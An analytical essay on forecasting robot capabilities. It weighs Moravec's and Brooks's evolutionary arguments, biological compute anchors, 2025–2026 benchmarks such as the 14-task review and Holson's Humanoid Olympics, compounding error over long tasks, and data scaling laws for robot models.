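In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) judged how hard different abilities are by how long they took to evolve. By his figures, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks concluded that the hard part of intelligence is moving around in a changing world and sensing it well enough to survive and reproduce.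 He argued that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "rather simple" once an animal has those abilities, because they followed so quickly.

Moravec had measured evolution's speed by the growth of nervous systems, which he thought doubled about every 15 million years. Brooks's version of the argument predicts that most of the work will come before robots can do anything that looks clever, but it doesn't predict when they will get there.

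Brooks considered a rival explanation, that the invention of symbols was the breakthrough and everything sped up afterwards. If so, AI researchers could skip the early stages and begin with symbols. He rejected this because robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than his own, which connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours. Two of his robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars with four infrared sensors each. They avoided obstacles, wandered and followed moving objects, and the whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

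Brooks's dates are weaker evidence than they look. Modern estimates put some of them later, though the argument needs only rough proportions. More seriously, about 84% of his 3.5 billion years passed before the first fish, and much of that time was spent evolving cell chemistry that robots don't need. Even without the years before fish, the period from the first fish to the first humans is about 220 times as long as the time since the first humans. This supports Brooks's argument only if the time an ability took to evolve is a good measure of how hard it is to build.

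Erdil observes that people built chatbots that speak fluent English before they built autonomous robots. This fits Brooks's view that language is easier than physical skill, but counts against his view that language has to build on a body that already senses and acts. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system could in theory learn even physical intuition without a body, although a body would make this much easier. Robots need physical skill whether or not intelligence requires a body.

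### Moravec's paradox

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. Moravec recalled the result as a shock. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, chess computers at Carnegie Mellon ranked among the world's top 100 players, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

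Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, have been harder for machines than formal reasoning. In 1991, Moravec estimated that average computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

He attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. People don't notice these skills because everybody has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are bad at it, but before computers they had nothing better to compare themselves with.

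Erdil argues that a skill's evolutionary age can't fully explain how hard it is for machines to match. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. For a skill to be hard to match, he adds, natural selection must also have strongly favoured improving it, as it did with eyesight. Selection for better communication was weaker because being good at communicating brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it.

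Erdil also suggests why the paradox surprises people. We tend to call a task easy if almost everyone does it about equally well, which happens when the underlying ability has evolved over a long time. A large gap between average and excellent performers may therefore suggest that machines will learn the task sooner. On this basis he expected software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be automated before plumbing, car repair and surgery. One commenter objected that sporting ability also varies enormously, and that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however much they trained.

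Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for machines and vice versa, a claim known as Moravec's paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. He says researchers discuss the tasks that interest them, which are mostly easy for people and hard for machines or the reverse, and seldom those that are easy for both or hard for both.

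| | Easy for computers | Hard for computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | measuring how bright an image is, noughts and crosses (little discussed) | playing football (much discussed) |
| **Hard for people** | searching the web (much discussed) | predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts (little discussed) |

Tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both, get little discussion. If they are left out, what is hard for people will seem easy for computers and the reverse, even if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. Narayanan adds that the reasoning programs Moravec admired worked only in closed worlds with fixed rules, such as chess or stacking blocks, and broke down on open-ended problems that needed common sense.

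Narayanan also gives a counterexample from perception. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning on graphics chips suddenly improved it. Most of the scientific ideas already existed in the 1980s. A forecaster who relied on the paradox in 2010 would have missed this improvement, and Narayanan warns that a similar surprise could happen in robotics.

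I find his objection convincing against the paradox as a law about tasks in general.

This objection is weaker against the narrower historical point, because the laboratories of the 1970s worked on both kinds of task and got much further with one of them. The gap has also lasted a long time. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes that the most capable robot in a typical household is still a vacuum cleaner. But how long a skill has been difficult is weak evidence of how much longer it will stay difficult.

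### Why evolution's success might mislead

The evidence from evolution also has a selection problem. Imagine two universes, each with a million planets that have life. Intelligent beings evolve on 900,000 planets in the first universe and, by an extraordinary fluke, on only one in the second. In either universe, any intelligent beings who study their past will find that intelligence evolved on their planet. So the fact that people evolved doesn't, on its own, show that this was likely. Chalmers's argument works only if it was reasonably likely, since engineers can't count on the same luck.

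Philosophers disagree about how much this observation selection effect weakens the evidence from evolution. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Every civilisation in both universes finds that intelligence evolved in its past, so this observation favours neither universe. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence is evidence for universes with many observers, which makes the first universe 900,000 times more likely than it otherwise seemed. Shulman and Bostrom note that the same rule would make someone certain that there are infinitely many observers like them, if they initially gave the idea any chance at all. Anyone who finds this hard to accept needs evidence from biology to judge which universe is more likely.

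Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, provides some evidence about how hard an ability is to evolve. Observers will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find it in other branches of the family tree. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose it initially seems equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of the planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

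Moravec had already used octopuses and crows in this way. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. The human line split from the crow line about 300 million years ago and from the elephant line about 100 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

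The history of evolution is better evidence about robot skills than about human-level intelligence. An octopus's arm, a crow's beak and an elephant's trunk have little in common mechanically, and the ability to control each one evolved separately. Skilled manipulation therefore probably wasn't a fluke, at least once animals had nervous systems.

Luck could still have played a role earlier in evolution. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and all these animals inherited theirs from the same worm-like ancestor. Eyes developed separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins from one family, which also goes back to a common ancestor. Shulman adds in a set of slides that the ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, or that the step from crow to human may have been the improbable one. No other species has reached human-level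 intelligence, perhaps because evolving it is very hard, or because the first species to do so prevents others from doing the same.

Selection effects also weaken Brooks's inference from time to difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everybody fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful attempt, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so you couldn't tell from the times that one lock is normally a hundred times harder than another. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

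Human reasoning could be such a lock. Its quick evolution on Earth may be a selection effect, since otherwise no one would be here to observe it. But the model limits how often this can have happened. With seven such locks, and 1.1 billion habitable years left on Earth, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would have produced it as early as Earth did. The model also implies that at most one lock opened in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

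### Two computing budgets, seventeen zeros apart

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to use biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra considered six biological comparisons, or anchors. None is a forecast for robots, but two of them show that anyone estimating from biology has to decide which computing to count. The evolution anchor counts all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. The lifetime anchor counts only what one human brain does while it grows up, which takes about 32 years, or a billion seconds.

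| Anchor | Brains running at once | Seconds | Operations a second in each brain | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Evolution | 10²¹ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁴ | 10⁴¹ |

The evolution figures come from Ahuja and Schmidt (2023). Their paper, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explains that Cotra assumed the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode worm. The lifetime row is a simple multiplication using Cotra's central estimate for the brain. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives about 10²⁷ for the lifetime anchor and 10²⁸ for Cotra's median. It considers even 10²⁷ low, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

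The evolution total is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime total. It includes 10²¹ times as many brains over 10⁷ times as many seconds, though each brain does only 1/10¹¹ as much computation per second. Closing that gap takes about 56 doublings of computing power, or more than a century at one doubling every two years. The anchors differ so widely because the evolution anchor includes the computation done by every animal that lived along the way, whereas the lifetime anchor rests on the assumption that developers start with something as good as a newborn's brain.

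Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and the lifetime anchor 5%. She put the most weight on estimates based on existing neural networks, which fall between the two, at roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. They use the formula

training operations = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α,

where *F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, *P* is its number of parameters (adjustable values), and *K* and α describe how the need for data grows with *P*. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how long the model has to act before it can tell whether it did well. Cotra thought *H* could be anything from a second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

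Some robot work is at the low end of this range. Cotra listed repetitive, dexterous factory jobs, such as tying knots, gluing and folding, among those that short-horizon models could probably do. Whether a knot has held, for example, is clear within seconds. However, the formula covers only computing, and developers would still have to collect the physical experience used in training.

Critics disagree about whether the evolution anchor is too low or too high. Ahuja and Schmidt report Jennifer Lin's objection that a rerun of evolution would also need a complex world and bodies with sensors and limbs. Estimates of the extra computation range from about 10²⁹, which is negligible, to 10⁶⁰ for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Allowing for selection effects could add a factor of up to a million. Marius Hobbhahn, however, would cut the anchor's weight to 3% because evolution is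 such an inefficient way to search. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate their own upper limit of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. Limits this far apart don't exclude much, but they do show that Moravec left out the computation needed for training when he forecast when a computer could run something like a brain. *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute over Cotra's work, attributes this criticism to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the right amount of computation for training was somewhere between that of a childhood and that of the whole of evolution.

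### What the size of a nervous system leaves out

Moravec's comparison relies on the number of neurons in animals and on processing power in robots. These measure how much computing is available, not how well an animal or a robot uses it. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a honeybee just under a million, yet both can fly, land and find food. Erdil estimates that a single H100, a common data-centre chip, has roughly as much raw processing power as the human brain. Since AI systems also train on far more data than a person receives, he infers that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks that people still do better.

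Some of that advantage is inborn, but the genome is too small to describe a finished brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which is less than a gigabyte. Recording the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100,000 gigabytes, at one byte each. Erdil concludes that genes specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that the rest is learned from experience. On this view, evolution resembles designing a neural network and its training method more than training the network. Developers who copy a good design therefore avoid much of the computation counted in the evolution anchor, but they have to find the design first.

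The senses also process information before it reaches the brain. The retina detects edges and movement, adjusts for contrast and predicts what is coming next, and according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* this shrinks the signal by orders of magnitude. Bodies can simplify control in a similar way. The robots Tom and Jerry needed only 256 logic gates partly because Brooks had set each sensor to respond at a particular distance, so the program didn't have to calculate how far away an obstacle was. Brooks has more recently made a related argument about touch in human hands.

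*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes a seven-year-old who can open drawers, catch a flying toy and play the piano. She learned all of this with one body in seven years, so the amount of data can't explain her lead over robots. She opens an unfamiliar drawer on the first try by combining the reaching, grasping and pulling movements she already knows. Robot developers can try to build a similar structure for combining movements into their machines, or to make up for its absence with far more recorded experience than any child has.

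## What can robots do now, and how does that compare with Moravec's schedule?

Moravec predicted when his robots would arrive, and four of his dates, from 2005 to 2020, have passed. Checking those predictions requires a fair assessment of what robots can do, which company videos rarely provide. The broadest attempt at such an assessment is the review by Rivière and Denain, who judged how well robots could do 14 specific tasks in February 2026.

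### Fourteen tasks, five levels

Rivière and Denain chose five industrial tasks, six household tasks and three navigation tasks. For each task, they looked for the robot that did it best, whatever its shape, and considered its reliability, speed, cost and ability to handle new objects and places. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or that a person controls remotely, which rules out most industrial robots now in use. Then they placed each task on a five-level scale.

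| Level | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | robots have shown only fragments of the task | assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability | sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
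| Pilot deployment | robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope | carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value | picking and placing varied items, underwater inspection |

All three navigation tasks had left the laboratory, but only one of the eleven that involve handling objects had.

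Warehouse picking suits robots unusually well because the company controls the building, each pick is a short job that doesn't depend on the one before, and a person can handle the rare item the robot can't pick. Two examples are Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch. Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers and seems to do it faster than people, but it costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and an employee still has to bring it to the right spot before it can start.

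Underwater inspection is easier than its harsh setting suggests, because the robot doesn't have to handle anything. It travels, films a pipe or a cable and comes back, and a small error in its position rarely ruins the job. Advanced Navigation's Hydrus can do this at depths of up to 300 metres and costs about $45,000, while competing machines cost over $1 million. Rivière and Denain estimate from years of commercial use that such vehicles are well over 99% reliable, though the makers publish no official figures.

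Furniture assembly involves planning, tools, two-handed work and parts of many shapes. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley picks up planks and holds them in position. It can handle only one type of plank, a person drives all the screws, and the last plank has special handles that make it easier to grip. To do the full task, a robot would have to build a piece of furniture it had not trained on, in at most four times the time a person needs.

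Robots have demonstrated more of the cooking task. Chefs, including one with two Michelin stars, use a robot called Zippy to cook meat on a hot plate, and other robots have made an omelette and fried shrimp. But people peel and cut Zippy's ingredients first. Rivière and Denain also defined the task strictly, requiring the robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted. They acknowledge that this test is harder than their furniture test. Cooking might have been rated a level higher under an easier definition. The laundry task, by contrast, leaves out shirts that need unbuttoning and lets the robot take ten times as long as a person.

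Robots can be much better at a narrow version of a task than at the general one. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoid robots plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. Yet no robot had tried to connect the cables inside a PC case, where there is little room and the robot can't see much. The company Figure has a humanoid that loads a dishwasher, adds detergent and starts the wash, but it doesn't handle forks or knives.

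Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That argument is stronger for the faster robots. In 20 hours, a robot at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, close to a full shift, but a robot at a tenth of human speed does only two. The delay matters less in a home, since the owner can go out while the robot works.

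### Ten medals in three and a half months

Holson wrote his list of challenges in September 2025, after a humanoid sports event in Beijing disappointed him. He wanted to see robots do chores. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* contains 15 tasks, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events (doors, laundry, basic tools, fingertip work and wet jobs). Entrants had to film the robot working on its own, at normal speed and without cuts. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took himself.

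Holson picked the tasks to expose four weaknesses of robots that learn from teleoperated examples. These robots usually couldn't feel forces at the wrist, had no sense of touch, had little control over individual fingers and were accurate only to about one to three centimetres. These weaknesses matter little for folding a towel, but Holson thought they would matter for spreading peanut butter or turning a key. He therefore expected it to take a year or more before robots could do the hardest tasks, and guessed three to ten years for hanging up a dress shirt.

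*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, published by Physical Intelligence on 22 December 2025, describes ten tasks that the company's robots completed: going through a self-closing door, using a key, washing a greasy pan, turning a sock inside out, folding an inside-out T-shirt, making a peanut butter sandwich, picking up mock dog mess with a bag, cleaning peanut butter off their own fingers, washing a window and wiping a counter. Scientific American counted 11, probably because it included an orange that a robot peeled with a tool, which was against the rules.

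Only 52% of attempts succeeded, but the robots got 72% of the way through a task on average. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data. The robots had no force sensors, but Holson told Scientific American that cameras near the fingers let them judge forces by watching things bend or squash, such as bread under the knife. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

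For comparison, Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, without the company's pretraining on robot data, for the same tasks. That model succeeded at none of them and got 9% of the way through on average. The company was testing its own product, but the gap is too large for generous scoring to explain. A few hours of examples were enough only for a model that had already learned from many other robot tasks.

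The results are weaker evidence of how the robots would do with other people's belongings. Holson suspected that a different table, lighting or sock might make them fail, and he said that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times more data. The robot with the key also had an easier task than the one he had set. It picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson wanted the robot to take a key ring dropped into its hand by a person and sort out the right key without putting anything down.

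Two other teams won medals that Physical Intelligence had not. IHMC Robotics got a robot through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics had one roll up matched socks. The medals still unclaimed were for a self-closing push door, the dress shirt, the orange and the stricter version of the key task. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed that its robot had peeled an orange by hand, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's had with a tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). The company also claimed faster times with the key and the sock, though all these figures are its own.

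Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away, and after these results he said at least six.

### A harder list, still unclaimed

In January 2026 Holson published 15 more tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several need speed, which none of the first 15 did, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammering in a nail and throwing a yo-yo. Others need strength and reach, such as getting a fitted sheet onto a mattress. Robots also have to open a paperback at page 67, sort a poker hand without showing it to an opponent, and get into a car and fasten the seat belt. Readers had complained that some robots in the first round waved a sponge about without cleaning much, so Holson added a task that requires cleaning up a large ketchup spill without leaving any residue.

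He described the state of the art as "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". The hardest task may be putting a cover on a duvet, which the robot has 46 minutes to do.

More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks. This is some evidence that they are harder, but it doesn't prove that robots can't yet do them. The first list was solved quickly because one company decided to spend a few weeks on it, and laboratories may since have preferred to work on reliability or jobs for customers.

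There is independent evidence about one of the tasks, hammering nails. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids struggled with it at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in August 2026. At the same games a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. The winner a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. But a photograph in OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) shows officials putting out a fire after one humanoid hit the barrier at the end of the final. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told OPB that true progress would mean humanoids working on their own for hours in warehouses and factories and producing real economic value.

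Some robots have moved a little closer to that. In May 2026, Understanding AI's writer watched a robot from the company Galbot take boxes off shelves in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute. It needed about 40 seconds for each box, and Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot still had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked, but this reportedly took five minutes, much less work than reprogramming a factory arm.

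Developers have also reported models that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration. None of this has clearly moved any of the 14 tasks up a level, and Rivière and Denain had not changed their ratings by mid-August. Three of Holson's new challenges (making a bed, taking out the rubbish and frying an egg) overlap with tasks on their list. Physical Intelligence had already shown a robot making a bed, but Holson's version requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows, all in one uncut video.

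Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found much worse performance, with robots failing about 88% of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). That average depends heavily on which tasks and robots the testers choose. Physical Intelligence's 52% came after hours of extra training on each task, so the two numbers don't contradict each other.

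### Fifty steps at 99%

Most of these demonstrations last a few minutes, and small failure rates add up over longer jobs. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. For 50 steps at 99% each,

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

so the robot finishes the whole job only about 60% of the time. To finish it 99% of the time, it could fail at no more than about one step in 5,000.

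This helps explain why laundries were early customers. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. At that rate, it failed on about five napkins, and each failure affected only one napkin. If the 850 folds had been successive steps in a single job, the robot would have had about a 0.6% chance of completing it.

The calculation changes if the robot can notice a mistake and put it right. Suppose it corrects a fraction *r* of its failures. Its chance of getting past each step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and the chances of finishing all 50 steps become:

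| Success at each step on the first try | No mistakes corrected | Half corrected | 90% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 28.2% | 77.8% |
| 99% | 60.5% | 77.8% | 95.1% |

A robot that makes a mistake on one step in 20 but corrects nine out of ten mistakes will finish a task more often than one that makes a mistake on one step in 100 and never detects it.

Robots can already recover from some errors. A robot from Skild AI straightened misaligned earphones while putting them into their case, and Figure's package-sorting humanoid recovered from occasional problems during an hour-long uncut video. But the roboticist Jonathan Roberts, in *Beyond Spectacle*, calls error recovery the hardest part of a complex task, because the robot must recognise that something has gone wrong before it can decide what to do next. At the Beijing games, a cable lying at the wrong angle or a package that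 shifted unexpectedly could cause difficulty. A model trained only on successful examples also has little opportunity to learn how to correct mistakes, because those examples contain few of them.

A robot can't fix every mistake by trying again. It can pick up a sock it dropped, but an egg would break, and a cooking step done too late can ruin the dish even if the robot eventually does it correctly.

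Real failures aren't independent either. Bad lighting may spoil every step of one attempt and none of the next, so flawless runs are more common than the formula suggests for the same average success rate per step. But a small error can also leave an object in a position the robot has never seen, making the next step more likely to fail. The formula is best for showing how fast the requirements rise with the length of a job.

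The robot also has to remember which steps it has done. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, which compresses what the robot has seen into text. Understanding AI puts the system's limit at 15 minutes, whereas rebuilding an engine or fitting kitchen cabinets takes hours.

### Scoring the schedule

Moravec gave a date for each stage in the later edition of his *Robots* slides. The abstract above those slides gives earlier dates, with mapping vacuum cleaners around 2005 and the first universal robots some time after 2010. The table uses the later dates from the slides, which are more favorable to his forecast.

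| Date | What Moravec expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | large industrial markets for robots with 3D "navigation heads" | technology about two years late, market much later |
| 2010 | mass-market vacuum cleaners that map the home | right about the product, somewhat early |
| 2015 | utility robots with arms and programs for several tasks | missed, with only limited pilots by 2026 |
| 2020 | universal robots that do most simple chores | missed, and still missing in October 2026 |

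Moravec helped found a company, Seegrid, to build the navigation heads he had described. Its robots pull loads through warehouses and factories, finding their way with four stereo cameras on a head. A worker walks a robot along a route once, and the robot can then repeat it. This is close to what Moravec had described, but Seegrid had sold only its first dozen by late 2007. In the 2008 revision of *Rise of the Robots*, he counted a "paltry" 10,000 commercial mobile robots worldwide, from companies that were mostly struggling or defunct. Demand did exist, and Amazon alone has since deployed more than a million robotic units, although most of them have limited autonomy.

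Moravec's best forecast was for vacuum cleaners. He expected a small machine that would map the home, plan its own routes, recharge itself and empty its dust into a larger container. Two years before his deadline, the popular Roomba still moved at random and got trapped in clutter, as Moravec complained. Vacuums that map a home later became ordinary products. Rivière and Denain value the market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion. Because these machines can do so little, they take its size as a sign of how much people want help with repetitive chores.

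**Utility robots.** The step Moravec expected, from vacuum cleaners to robots with arms, hadn't happened by 2015. Among the machines in the Epoch AI review, the closest match may be a wheeled, one-armed robot from Loki Robotics, which the company says has worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months. It cleans, takes rubbish bags out of the building and uses the lift. But it can't close the bags, it is roughly ten times slower than a person at taking out the rubbish, and remote operators have had to help with many unusual situations.

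No company sells a universal robot, one that can do most simple chores on its own. Humanoids deployed today mostly move fairly rigid objects, turn packages over, pack boxes and fold clothes, according to the roboticist Chris Paxton, cited by Understanding AI. Companies look for jobs that vary too much for ordinary automation but not too much for current AI.

The 2020 date was already a postponement. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted person-sized robots with lizard-like minds by 2010, and he left that date in place in 2008. The chores he named for them were vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. Sixteen years after that deadline, robots vacuum homes and, in a few cities, deliver meals, but each machine is built for one job. Rivière and Denain rated robots as having significant limits in taking out the garbage, even in the laboratory.

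Moravec's order has been no more accurate than his dates, since laboratories have been working on the abilities of all four generations at once. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence released a model that improves through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Skild AI pretrains its models in simulation on a huge scale, and Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's language models to help them keep track of a chore. So robots have crude forms of abilities that Moravec expected in the 2030s and later, but they still can't reliably do the simple chores he expected to come first.

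### The computers arrived first

Moravec's forecasts for computing did much better. His 2003 schedule put the first universal robot at 10,000 MIPS, and his 2008 article put it at 20,000. There he noted that a $1,099 Apple laptop delivered about 10,000 MIPS and that a few expensive desktop machines reached 50,000. By his figures, computers powerful enough for this lizard-like robot were on sale by 2008, although the robot itself still isn't.

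The price of brain-equivalent computing is harder to determine. To meet Moravec's target of 100 trillion instructions a second for $1,000 by about 2030, the price had to fall 25-fold, or 4.6 halvings, from the Foresight Institute's 2009 figure. It would have reached $1,000 in about 2018 if it halved every two years, or in about 2023 if it halved every three. Either rate would have met the target early, though the $1,000 price is an extrapolation, not a quoted price.

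Robots can carry that much computing. Daily News' *Agibot's Genie G2 Wins Two Gold Medals at Humanoid Robot Games* reports that the Genie G2, a Chinese robot that competed in Beijing, has an onboard controller rated at 2,070 trillion operations a second, about 20 times Moravec's figure for the brain. Makers usually quote such ratings for arithmetic on very short numbers, while Moravec meant operations like adding two ten-digit numbers. Even if the rating were cut tenfold to account for this, the robot would have twice the computing power he thought a human brain needed. One of its medals was for a firefighting event in which the load was too heavy for its grippers, so engineers had fitted a hook to its wrist and a tilted bucket to its base.

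The Genie's controller exceeds Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, yet nobody has shown a robot that can put a cover on a duvet. Taken literally, the test he set for his own theory now counts against it. He expected such a result to reveal some fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack, but there are more ordinary explanations.

Moravec may have underestimated how much computing it takes to match the human brain. If Dettmers is right that it takes ten million times more than Moravec thought, and the same correction applies to lizards, then even a lizard-like robot needs about 100 times the rated computing power of the Genie's controller. Carlsmith's estimate is only ten times Moravec's. It would delay the computers for a lizard-like robot by just a few years, which is too little to explain how far robots are behind Moravec's schedule.

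Robots' bodies may also have held them back more than Moravec expected. He wrote in 2008 that arms adequate for manual work already existed and that only the artificial brain was missing. But Physical Intelligence ran into two problems that better software would not have solved. Its robot couldn't attempt the dress shirt because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

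The comparison that Physical Intelligence ran on Holson's tasks points to a third explanation, a lack of training data. Both models had the hours of examples for each task, but only the one with previous robot training succeeded at any of them. A faster computer on the robot would not have given the other model that experience. Cheap computing still helped indirectly, since pretraining a large model takes a great deal of computation. The company concludes that missing data is the main reason for Moravec's paradox. The web has plenty of text and pictures that can teach a model to talk and to recognise a frying pan, but people don't write down how to move an arm to scrub one, and most of them couldn't explain it.

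## Does more training data make robots predictably better?

If a lack of data is the main thing holding robots back, as Physical Intelligence believes, robots should improve as companies record more examples. A forecaster could estimate how fast from the rate of collection and how much each extra hour of data helps. Several groups have measured the effect of extra data since 2025. More data usually helped, but the groups disagree widely about how much, partly because they measured different things.

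### How a scaling law works

When researchers train neural networks on more data, the error often falls along a smooth curve. A common formula for it is

error = *E* + (*Dc* / *D*)^*a*.

*D* is the amount of training data, in hours or number of examples. *E* is the floor, the error that would remain even with unlimited data. Robot models have a floor because people do the same job in different ways. One person reaches around a mug from the left and another from the right, so no model can predict every recorded movement exactly.

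The rest of the formula, (*Dc* / *D*)^*a*, is the reducible error. *Dc* is a constant in the same units as *D*, and it sets the height of the curve. The exponent *a* sets how steeply the error falls. To halve the reducible error, developers have to multiply their data by 2^(1/*a*), so small differences in *a* matter enormously:

| Exponent *a* | Effect of doubling the data | Data needed to halve the reducible error |
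|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | reducible error falls by 19% | about 10 times as much |
| 0.1 | reducible error falls by 7% | about 1,000 times as much |

A company that doubled its data every year would take a little over three years to halve the reducible error in the first case and ten years in the second.

Leaving out the floor, *E*, can also make a forecast too optimistic. Suppose a model's error is 0.10 and the floor accounts for 0.04 of it. With *a* = 0.3, ten times the data reduces the error to 0.07, but a forecast without the floor would put it at 0.05. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a curve without a floor is a straight line, and a curve with one gradually flattens. The two can look the same until the flattening starts, so a forecaster may extend a straight line without realizing there is a floor.

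### What GEN-0 predicted

The published test with the most data is in Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 post. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

Small models couldn't make use of so much data. Generalist AI tested models of different sizes on a long task kept out of the training data. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, which the company calls ossification. Models with 6 billion kept improving, and 7 billion did better still. The company describes this as a phase transition, but its post names only these three sizes, with a wide gap between the first two. The results would also fit a gradual change that starts anywhere above 1 billion parameters.

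To measure the effect of data, the company pretrained models on different portions of its dataset and then gave each the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16. The company fitted the curves with

*L*(*D*) = (*Dc* / *D*)^*a*,

where *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences. For a set of clothes-handling tasks, which includes buttoning and hanging, it used the formula to estimate the error with a billion sequences. The formula has no floor, so it implies that enough data would bring the error as close to zero as anyone liked. That can't be right if people button shirts in more than one way.

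*L* is the next-action error, the gap between the model's predicted movements and the recorded ones. It does not measure how often robots finish the task. A one-centimetre error is harmless while a gripper crosses a table but ruins an attempt to put a key in a lock. A model can also have a high error because it predicted a different route that would have worked just as well.

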